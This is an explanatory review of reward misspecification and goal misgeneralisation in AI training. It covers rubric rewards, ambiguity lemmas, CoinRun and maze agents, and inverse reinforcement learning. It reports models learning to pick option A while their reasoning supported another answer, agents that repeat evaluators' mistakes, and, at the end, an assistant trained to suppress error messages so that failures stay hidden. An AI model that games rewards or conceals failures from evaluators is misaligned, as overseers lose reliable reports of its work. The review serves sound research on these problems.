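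This resembles the theorem, with completeness as a rewarded attribute and conciseness as a neglected one, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one training run per condition. When judging without a rubric, the panel was also told to count false claims and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, so its standard favoured what the rubrics had neglected. The overall rating fell by 1.02 on the original questions, but by only 0.24 on questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria.

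### Missing criteria or added-up points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to scoring by weighted sum. When points add up, an answer can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points elsewhere. Suppose a rubric gives 1 point each for telling a patient to call an ambulance and for four routine pieces of advice. Although the rubric includes the emergency, an answer with all the routine advice and no ambulance scores 4 out of 5, while one that only says to call an ambulance scores 1.

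The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and measured two things in medicine. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, for example that an answer must state an emergency referral clearly. The main medical results for the smaller model, averaged over three runs for each trained version, were:

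| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

ProRubric, the proposed remedy, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as the stages of a medical consultation, and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a "failure clause", which specifies a fault that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care.

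Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, or about a third. Asking the judge for a single score on the whole list recovered 10.7. Answers that were 42% shorter recovered only about 1 point, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Because these experiments changed the scoring and kept the criteria fixed, they are stronger causal evidence than the correlations in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

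More than 60% of the loss remained even under ProRubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to points still adding up between groups, which lets a model neglect one group and collect credit in the others. But the single-group version has no other group in which to make up lost points, and its appropriateness was still only 36.9. This suggests that something besides compensation between criteria contributed to the loss. The test is imperfect, though, because in about two thirds of cases all the sampled answers to a question received the same reward, which left the model little to learn from.

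Missing criteria are a plausible candidate. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured the effect on the reward. Rewording an answer changed it by about 1 point. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points, and deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9. Recommending a needless, risky test raised it by only 0.3, because no criterion penalised it. Grouping the criteria can't do much about a fault that no criterion covers. It turned the 0.3 gain into a loss of 1.4, still close to the effect of rewording, whereas ProRubric's failure clauses increased the loss to 5.8.

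Writing the missing prohibitions into the reward had a less clear effect on the trained model. Removing the failure clauses from ProRubric lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. A direct test would add criteria against padding and false claims to an ordinary rubric and train again. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest targeted negative criteria as a next step but did not try them.

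The change in appropriateness also differs between subjects. With a weighted sum, it fell by 28.9 points in medicine on the test questions for this comparison, by 11.2 in science and by 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Science criteria often ask for a full derivation, so naming a concept earns little credit. In science, changing how the original criteria were combined recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites them, recovered 7.5. Judgements without a rubric are unreliable in science too, where one judge model preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and another preferred it in 90.3%.

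In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a different weakness, which is that the criteria stay the same throughout training. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one graded each model's answers on separate benchmarks. In medicine, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

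Their remedy drops a random part of each rubric at every training step. It scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria so that the rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is absent. With about half the criteria dropped at each step, the stronger judge's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping similar criteria together helped further, because otherwise a near-duplicate could still reward the same trick.

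These results are better evidence about judging errors than about missing criteria. Both judges use the same list of criteria for each benchmark question, so the gap between their scores shows where they disagree about what the answer contains. The remedy also can't add a consideration missing from the training list. Such omissions could partly explain a decline in the stronger judge's score, because the benchmarks have their own criteria, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of omissions from that of judging errors.

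Together, the medical experiments support both explanations, but for different kinds of damage. Under the weighted sum, a response loses few points for skipping a referral that the rubric mentions. Padding and needless tests go unpenalised because the rubric has no criteria against them, however the points are combined. Experimental evidence supports attributing about a third of the loss in appropriateness to the weighted sum, but the share due to missing criteria is still unknown.

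### Ambiguity or misspecification?

Economists have long studied contracts that fail to cover every eventuality. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare these contracts to reward functions, which they call "unintentionally and unavoidably misspecified". Whether "misspecified" fits an omission depends on whether one reads the reward as an instruction or as a quantity to maximise.

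Read as an instruction, "1 point per parcel" leaves open how the robot should treat the floor, and a human courier would probably avoid scratching it without being told. But when the robot maximises it as a reward, a clean floor is worth nothing, so the reward is misspecified wherever scuffing the floor saves a step. Most of the rubric results are also cases of misspecification, because extra material tends to earn points and there is no penalty for being less concise.

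A tiny penalty for scuff marks is enough to break a tie between routes, but if scuffing earns more reward, the penalty has to exceed that gain, which is about 0.008 when the tight turn saves one step. A penalty of 0.02 would then keep the floor clean, but 0.001 would be too small to change anything. The designer therefore has to know how much reward the robot can gain by damaging the floor, not just that floors matter.

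## Goals that training cannot tell apart

A designer who forgot about the floor can add a penalty for scuff marks. The robot whose training parcels are all red and all go to dock 3 already has the correct reward of 1 point for each parcel that reaches the dock on its label. Rewording that reward would not help while the training parcels stay the same.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. It occurs when the objective that training rewards, U, and a rival objective, U′, have exactly the same optimal policies under every training distribution. A training distribution describes how likely each kind of situation is, for example how likely the parcels are to have particular colours and labels.

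In the mail room, U gives a point for delivering a parcel to the dock on its label, and U′ gives a point for bringing a red thing to dock 3. The definition compares optimal policies, not the size of the rewards, so the ambiguity would remain even if U′ gave 50 points per parcel. But a single exception would formally remove it. If one training parcel in a million were red and addressed to dock 5, taking it to dock 3 would be optimal for U′ but not for U.

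Ambiguity matters only if the two objectives lead to different behaviour outside training. Friedl and colleagues say that U′ diverges substantially from U if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for U′ scores very badly on U. A distribution of red parcels addressed to dock 5 meets this condition. Blue parcels addressed to dock 5 do not, because U′ gives no points for blue parcels wherever they end up, so a robot can deliver them correctly and still be optimal for U′.

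### The impossibility lemma

Their Lemma 1 has three premises:

1. The training method may return any agent that acts optimally for U under every training distribution.
2. The training environment is ambiguous between U and U′.
3. U′ diverges substantially from U under some distribution outside training.

It follows that the method may return an agent that competently pursues U′ in new situations and does very badly by U there.

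The proof constructs such an agent, a robot that is optimal for U′ in every possible situation. By the second premise, its behaviour in training is also optimal for U, so by the first premise the method may return it. By the third premise, it fails in some situations, for example by taking a red parcel to dock 3 when it is addressed to dock 5.

The argument holds with only half of the second premise, that every policy optimal for U′ in training is also optimal for U. The reverse need not be true. For example, "Take red things to dock 3 through the left corridor" has fewer optimal policies than U, which allows either corridor, so the two goals are not ambiguous by the definition. A robot that learned this goal would still earn a perfect score in training and misdeliver parcels later, so the problem is somewhat wider than the definition suggests.

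### Honest answers and approved answers

Friedl and colleagues use the lemma to study whether developers can train a model to answer questions honestly. They define an honest answer as the one the model treats as most probable. Developers can't reliably tell what a model believes, so they can only reward answers that an evaluator judges to be true. The alternative to an honest agent is an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge to be true.

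The outcome depends on when the evaluator makes mistakes. Suppose the engineer who labels code always overlooks one kind of bug, and examples of it appear in training. A model loses reward each time it reports the bug, so if it can learn to predict the engineer's mistakes, its best policy is to repeat them. Friedl and colleagues prove that every fully capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. The reward is misspecified because it favours wrong answers.

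If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, honest answers and approved answers earn the same reward throughout training. Lemma 1 then applies, and the method may return either kind of agent. A developer who removes every labelling error from the training data turns a misspecified reward into an ambiguous one. This is an improvement because honesty is now among the optimal policies, but the reward does not favour it over giving approved answers.

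The formal setting is narrower than real conversation because it covers only questions about the value of some variable and assumes that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables.

### What the lemma leaves open

The lemma shows that a training method may return an agent with the wrong goal. It doesn't establish how often this will happen, and it depends mostly on the first premise. Friedl and colleagues formally define a method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may return either one, so the lemma is partly about what the developers know.

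The paper's abstract states more broadly that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but the proof doesn't establish this for methods that are not indifferent. If some network reliably learned to read labels even when it saw only red parcels, training it on feedback would produce the right goal every time. Whether such methods exist for the goals that matter is an empirical question.

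Real learning methods strongly favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on data in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the correct label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simple feature. This held across different architectures, optimisers and regularisation methods. If colour is simpler than printed text for the robot's network, the result suggests that the network would learn to rely on colour.

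It is hard to predict which features will be simple for a network to learn. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that features have no general, rigorous definition, so earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets whose features were easy to identify. They supply a definition and rigorously establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer, whereas modern language models have dozens.

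More data can overcome a preference for simplicity only if the simpler rule fails to predict some of it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe learning as compression, in which the preferred rule has the shortest total length, counting both its description and the extra information needed to reconstruct the data from it. Suppose the colour rule takes 10 bits to write down and the label rule takes 50. If every red parcel goes to dock 3, both rules predict the data perfectly, and the colour rule's total stays 40 bits shorter however many parcels there are. If 2% of the red parcels go to dock 5 instead, recording these exceptions adds about 0.14 bits per parcel to the colour rule's total, and after about 280 parcels the label rule's total is shorter. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks on a partly artificial benchmark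 moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order this theory predicts.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep language models close to their starting point, and *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that this biases them towards solutions near what they had already learned. A robot that could read labels before it saw a red parcel might therefore keep reading them, even though a network trained from scratch would go by colour.

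### CoinRun and the maze

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning, in 2021 and 2022, using small networks that played arcade-style games from screen pixels. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often straight past the coin.

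Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Even agents that had never seen a displaced coin missed it less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin must have had some influence on where they went.

The training run rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but its actor and critic learned different things. The critic estimated high values near the end of the level, and adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference across 950 images. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the actor was also aiming for it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, but in all 114 trials that got that far, the agent ran through it and kept moving right.

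In the first of two maze experiments, the goal was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. The agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until this region was quite large. This contrasts with the 2% result in CoinRun, probably because an agent that heads for the corner still ends up close to cheese that has moved only a few squares, so it loses little reward.

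In the second maze, which had a yellow gem and a red line, agents usually chose by colour rather than shape, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek could reverse this preference by changing only the random seed.

In the last game, an agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This game falls outside the strict definition of ambiguity because "collect keys" and "open chests" never had the same optimal policies: collecting keys without opening any chests would have earned nothing in training. The agent learned a mixture of the two goals that scored well when keys were scarce. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned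 to pursue keys more easily because it came across them more often than it earned a reward.

### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, created the same kind of ambiguity for language models. They turned school-level mathematics problems into 1,266 four-option multiple-choice questions whose wrong options reflected common mistakes. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training set and was shuffled among the four positions in the other. They trained Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with GRPO on each version and tested them on 135 new questions with shuffled answers.

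The reward was correct on every question. Apart from a separate reward for using the requested format, a model earned reward only by choosing the right option. But in the first version the right option was always A, so "choose the right answer" and "choose A" always earned the same reward.

Many models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% on the test after shuffled training and chose A a third of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it scored about 26%, close to chance, and chose A 99% of the time. For Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 82% to 31% and the share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept their high accuracy under the same reward, but size alone does not explain this, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model also learned to choose A.

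One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that GRPO compares answers within a group, so problems that a model already solves every time do not push it towards A. The push is strong when the model often fails, because choosing A is an easy way to turn failures into successes.

The models that learned the shortcut had not necessarily lost the ability to solve the problems. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B had to work out how much more one juice box cost than another. It correctly calculated 11 − 9 = 2, which was option D, and then chose A, which was 3. Mishra and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning supported the correct answer while its final choice was wrong. They used an automatic check for the right number in the reasoning and, separately, a judgement by GPT-4.1-mini:

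| Model | Shuffled training (judge) | Always-A training (judge) | Always-A training (number check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 16% |
| Gemma 3-1B | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Both measures rise for models in the middle of this ability range, but by quite different amounts. The judge also reported a mismatch in 31% of the smallest Gemma model's answers after ordinary shuffled training, so its figures for weak models are hard to interpret.

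The order of training may have strengthened the effect. The models first learned to give only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and only in the last stage to reason before answering. In the first two stages they answered before writing any reasoning, which especially favours giving a fixed letter. The shuffled runs went through the same stages and mostly showed little mismatch, so the order of training cannot be the whole cause.

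The habit of answering A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered A 77% of the time on average after always-A training, compared with 27% after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues then asked the models to choose between honest work and killing people for money as a career. The same model chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. This is a single prompt, but swapping the options shows that the model was choosing by position and had not learned to prefer violence.

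Removing the ambiguity afterwards did not reliably remove the habit. After 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, some models returned to normal, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, and the rate of harmful career choices fell only from 84% to 70%. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in models that answer questions about videos. Rewarding only the final answer could lead a model to ignore the video and guess from the wording. This shortcut appeared within a narrow range of training steps and with every random seed. A penalty for ignoring the video prevented the shortcut if introduced before it appeared, but was much less effective once the shortcut was established.

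Putting every correct answer at A is an extreme confound, and weaker confounds may have weaker effects. Checking each label for correctness would not have revealed the problem, because every label was correct.

### Training against the worst case

Randomly placed coins and shuffled answers help because pursuing the intended goal then earns more reward than pursuing its rival. The number of such situations needed in training depends on what the training optimises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary training, which maximises average reward, with training that minimises the largest shortfall from the best achievable reward.

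A level is one possible set-up of the environment. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the rival goal is also optimal for the true one. The proof of Lemma 1 requires this one-way condition. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the rival goal falls short of the best true reward by more than a fixed amount C.

Suppose 1 parcel in 1,000 is red but addressed to dock 5, and there is no discounting. A robot that reads labels earns an average of 1 point per parcel, and one that takes everything red to dock 3 earns 0.999. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it can stop with the colour-following robot. If half the parcels in deployment are red and addressed to dock 5, this robot will misdeliver that half.

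The first theorem generalises this example. Total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and training may return any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the rival goal in deployment, and that policy falls short of the best true reward there by more than βC on average, where β is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment. Training may return this policy because ignoring the true goal in a share α of levels lowers the average reward by at most α. Like Lemma 1, the theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible. It does not require strict ambiguity, since it allows a few distinguishing levels in training.

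The alternative uses regret, which is the gap between what a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level and V is the expected total reward. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest regret under the mix of levels that is worst for it. The colour-following robot has its highest regret, 1, when every parcel is red and addressed to dock 5. The label reader has a regret of 0 under every mix, so minimax regret training favours it even though these parcels were rare in the original training data.

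According to the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. This is because a policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε under every mix, including the deployment mix.

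Maximising the worst-case reward would not give the same guarantee. Suppose one dock is sometimes blocked, and no robot can earn any reward there. Every policy then has a worst-case reward of 0, so the label reader and the colour follower score the same. Regret at the blocked dock is also 0 for both robots, so their worst-case regret still depends on how they perform at the other docks.

The guarantee rests on two demanding assumptions. First, training must be able to produce levels that distinguish the goals. If the software that generates parcels never prints "dock 5" on a red one, both robots have zero regret in every available level, as in Lemma 1. The designer then needs another source of information, for instance by using a method that generates rival goals and having a person pick the right one. Second, the reward must be correct even in rare levels. If a fallible engineer judges code,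 a search for high regret could find exactly the examples the engineer misjudges and train the model to repeat those mistakes.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In each world, a mouse had a different goal: cheese that was usually in a corner, cheese that was usually on a dish, or chests that it opened with keys. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the mouse only on distinguishing levels.

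Ordinary training on random levels led to misgeneralisation until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. These thresholds and the 2% in CoinRun suggest that no single share is safe in every game. The regret-based methods stored the levels on which the mouse did worst and trained on them repeatedly. In the corner game, all of these methods generalised correctly with 1% distinguishing levels, where ordinary training failed.

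With fewer distinguishing levels, the methods' performance depended on how they found levels and estimated regret. The best combination also made random edits to stored levels and used a program that solved each maze to calculate the highest possible reward exactly. It was robust in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was a distinguishing one. Such a solver exists for small mazes but not for most practical tasks. The more realistic version estimated the highest possible reward from the mouse's best result so far in that level.

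This estimate failed in the chest game. The mouse rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the best recorded result was low, which made the calculated regret low too. The training method therefore missed the levels most needed for training. When the method also used random edits, it did worse than ordinary training.

In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In a further test they could, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The method then prevented misgeneralisation even when none of the original levels were distinguishing. The information missing from those levels came from the designer's choice of edits and from a reward that was still correct after the cheese had moved.

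## Rewards inferred from human choices

For many tasks nobody can write a reward that stays correct in new situations, so developers infer one from people's behaviour. They record how an expert does the task, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or ask people which of two attempts they prefer.

### Many rewards for one demonstration

Suppose a human courier always takes the left corridor to the dock. A reward of 1 point for going left explains this, and so does a reward of 2. A reward of zero for everything also fits this behaviour because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, it makes every policy optimal.

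Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward but adds no evidence about the courier, so a courier who slightly prefers the left corridor would appear to prefer it strongly.

Many later methods assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they follow a softmax policy, choosing action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). A larger β means fewer mistakes. Under this assumption, a courier with a zero reward would choose both corridors equally often. If the courier goes left on 73% of trips, the left corridor must be worth ln(73/27)/β more than the right one, or about 1 point if β = 1. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point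 about the closely related maximum-entropy models, and warns that the constant-reward example wrongly suggests that rewards are never identifiable.

### When the confusion matters

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into data, such as the choices of a person who has that reward. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from this source can separate R₁ from R₂, so the two belong to the same class. The intended use of the reward is another function, g, for example the calculation of an optimal policy. Mistaking R₁ for R₂ does no harm if g(R₁) = g(R₂). The ambiguity is therefore harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

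f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Any two rewards that the data cannot distinguish must be interchangeable for the intended use.

Suppose the courier's behaviour leaves open whether a delivery is worth 1 point or 2. Both values lead to the same best route, so a designer who only wants to plan routes can use either. But if each trip uses electricity worth 1.5 points, running the robot is worthwhile only if a delivery is worth 2.

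### Potential shaping

One way to alter a reward without changing the best policy is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, with zero for final states. The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows s. Over a whole run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions to the total are

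[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later state, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This term depends on where the robot starts, not on what it does, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount.

Take a robot with two states, the mail room and the dock. It can wait or move in either state, and it earns 1 point each time it carries a parcel from the mail room to the dock. Let γ = 0.9, and give the dock a potential of 10 and the mail room a potential of 0. A delivery now earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 10 points, the walk back costs 10, and each step of waiting at the dock costs 1. The new reward looks very different, but the ranking of plans stays the same:

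| Start | Plan | Original total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail room | Keep delivering | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Mail room | Deliver once, then wait at the dock | 1 | 1 |
| Mail room | Wait in the mail room | 0 | 0 |
| Dock | Go back and keep delivering | 4.74 | −5.26 |
| Dock | Wait at the dock | 0 | −10 |

From the dock, both totals fall by 10, which is the dock's potential. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any transformation other than potential shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive number can change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential shaping remains the only safe addition even when the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge about the environment's dynamics.

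### Rewards that agree in only one environment

Potential shaping is safe under any dynamics because its added terms cancel whatever the transition probabilities are. Other changes to the reward are safe only if those probabilities stay the same.

Suppose a robot can carry each parcel by hand or put it on a conveyor belt that sends it to dock A or dock B with equal probability. Under one reward, both docks are worth 1 point. Under another, dock A is worth 4 and dock B is worth −2. Carrying a parcel by hand is worth 0.5 under either reward. The belt has an average value of 1 under both, so both favour the belt. If the belt wears out and sends 90% of parcels to dock B, its average value is still 1 under the first reward, but under the second it falls to 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.4, and the robot should carry parcels by hand.

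The second reward could have been much further off. If it had given −122.75 points for dock A and 124.75 for dock B, the belt's average value would have been 1 when new and 100 when worn. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data reveals only the average reward of each action, the learned reward can give actions any average value wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. This result applies to rewards that depend on where an action leads. If the designer knows that the reward depends only on the current state and the action, reward can't be shifted between outcomes.

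### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

The following results from the same work describe what remains undetermined with unlimited data, if people really choose in the way the learning method assumes:

| Data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal, including a change of scale |
| Boltzmann-rational actions in every state | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's chance outcomes |
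| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of any parts of runs | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of any parts of runs | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale of the reward and, in some environments, almost everything except the order of the rewards |

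A designer can learn less from an expert's recorded runs than the first row suggests, because an optimal expert may never visit some reachable states. If the courier never enters the basement, the designer learns only that going there is no better than the courier's usual route, so the rewards inside could be almost anything.

Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfectly consistent ones. Suppose people always prefer a parcel that arrives in 10 minutes to one that takes 20, and always prefer either to a lost parcel. The designer can't tell from these choices whether a route that always takes 20 minutes is better than a shortcut that takes 10 minutes half the time and loses the parcel otherwise. But if people choose 10 minutes over 20 in 73% of comparisons and 20 minutes over a loss in 95%, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives reward differences of about 1 and 3. If a lost parcel is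 worth 0, the 20-minute delivery is worth about 3 and the 10-minute delivery about 4. The shortcut averages about 2, so the slower route is better. Asking people directly about gambles would also answer the question.

If the robot will work in the same environment, most of this ambiguity does not prevent it from calculating an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues identify error-free comparisons as the exception, for the reason the shortcut illustrates. They also prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each distinguishes some rewards that the other does not.

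Watching people in several environments can have the same effect. If the designer knows that carrying by hand is worth 0.5, they can infer from the courier's choices the belt's average value when it is new (1) and when it is worn (−1.4). These averages give two equations for the two dock values, and the only solution is 4 for dock A and −2 for dock B. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that, for rewards that depend only on the state and action, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes a demonstrator who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus.

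### Goals or mistakes

All these results assume that the designer knows how people turn goals into actions. If the courier takes the left corridor when it is one step longer than the right, the courier may like the left corridor, may want to be fast but misjudge the distance, or may want to be slow and choose correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot distinguish between such explanations.

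"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which includes all of the person's biases and turns any reward function into a policy. The observed policy is p(R). For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, for example one that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. More observation can't help, since this is true even with perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every state. A robot that tries to serve this person therefore has no safe policy. Whatever it does, there is a possible reward function under which it falls short of the optimum by at least half the largest shortfall any policy could have.

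Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations are then almost as short as any explanation can be:

- The person has a reward of zero and follows a fixed policy.
- The person greedily maximises a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do.
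- The person greedily minimises a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the policy and a few extra instructions. Any other explanation must also produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter. If a planner p and a reward R together explain the behaviour, so do the opposite reward −R and a planner that minimises wherever p maximises. This second explanation is about as short as the first, but a robot that adopted it would work against everything the person wants.

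Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of someone's goals and biases is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This is the weaker part of their case, because human behaviour is complicated too, and if goals and biases generate it, describing them might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. But even then the absurd explanations would be nearly as short, and simplicity would still give no clear reason to prefer R to −R.

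People do judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable that they did not learn from observation alone. A robot would need similar assumptions, and fairly modest ones rule out the worst explanations of a person's behaviour. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and add one of two other assumptions. One is that the person is close to optimal, which excludes someone who consistently minimises their own reward. The other is that the designer already knows the person's reward in some tasks and can learn the person's biases there before inferring rewards elsewhere.

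Shah and colleagues tested both versions in small grid worlds with simulated people, some of whom were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. A neural network learned how each one planned. Learning this could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and that loss was much larger than the gain. They therefore recommend combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

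It is less clear how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who chooses one of two options 99.9% of the time values it about 6.9 points more than the other. At 99.99%, the difference is 9.2 points, so changing the choice rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point raises the estimated difference by a third. The paper also identifies conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In its experiments, better models consistently gave better rewards.

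A known bias can even make a person's rewards easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one is. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. However, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so designers need to know which errors a method can tolerate.

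### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers of language models mostly infer rewards from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its score then serves as the reward. The people choosing may not see everything that matters, especially when the language model uses software in the background.

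*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that installs software while an evaluator reads only the log. The assistant can run the installation normally, skip it, or run it with error messages suppressed. When the log contains no message, the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, they rate a hidden failure higher than a visible one, so training favours suppressing errors.

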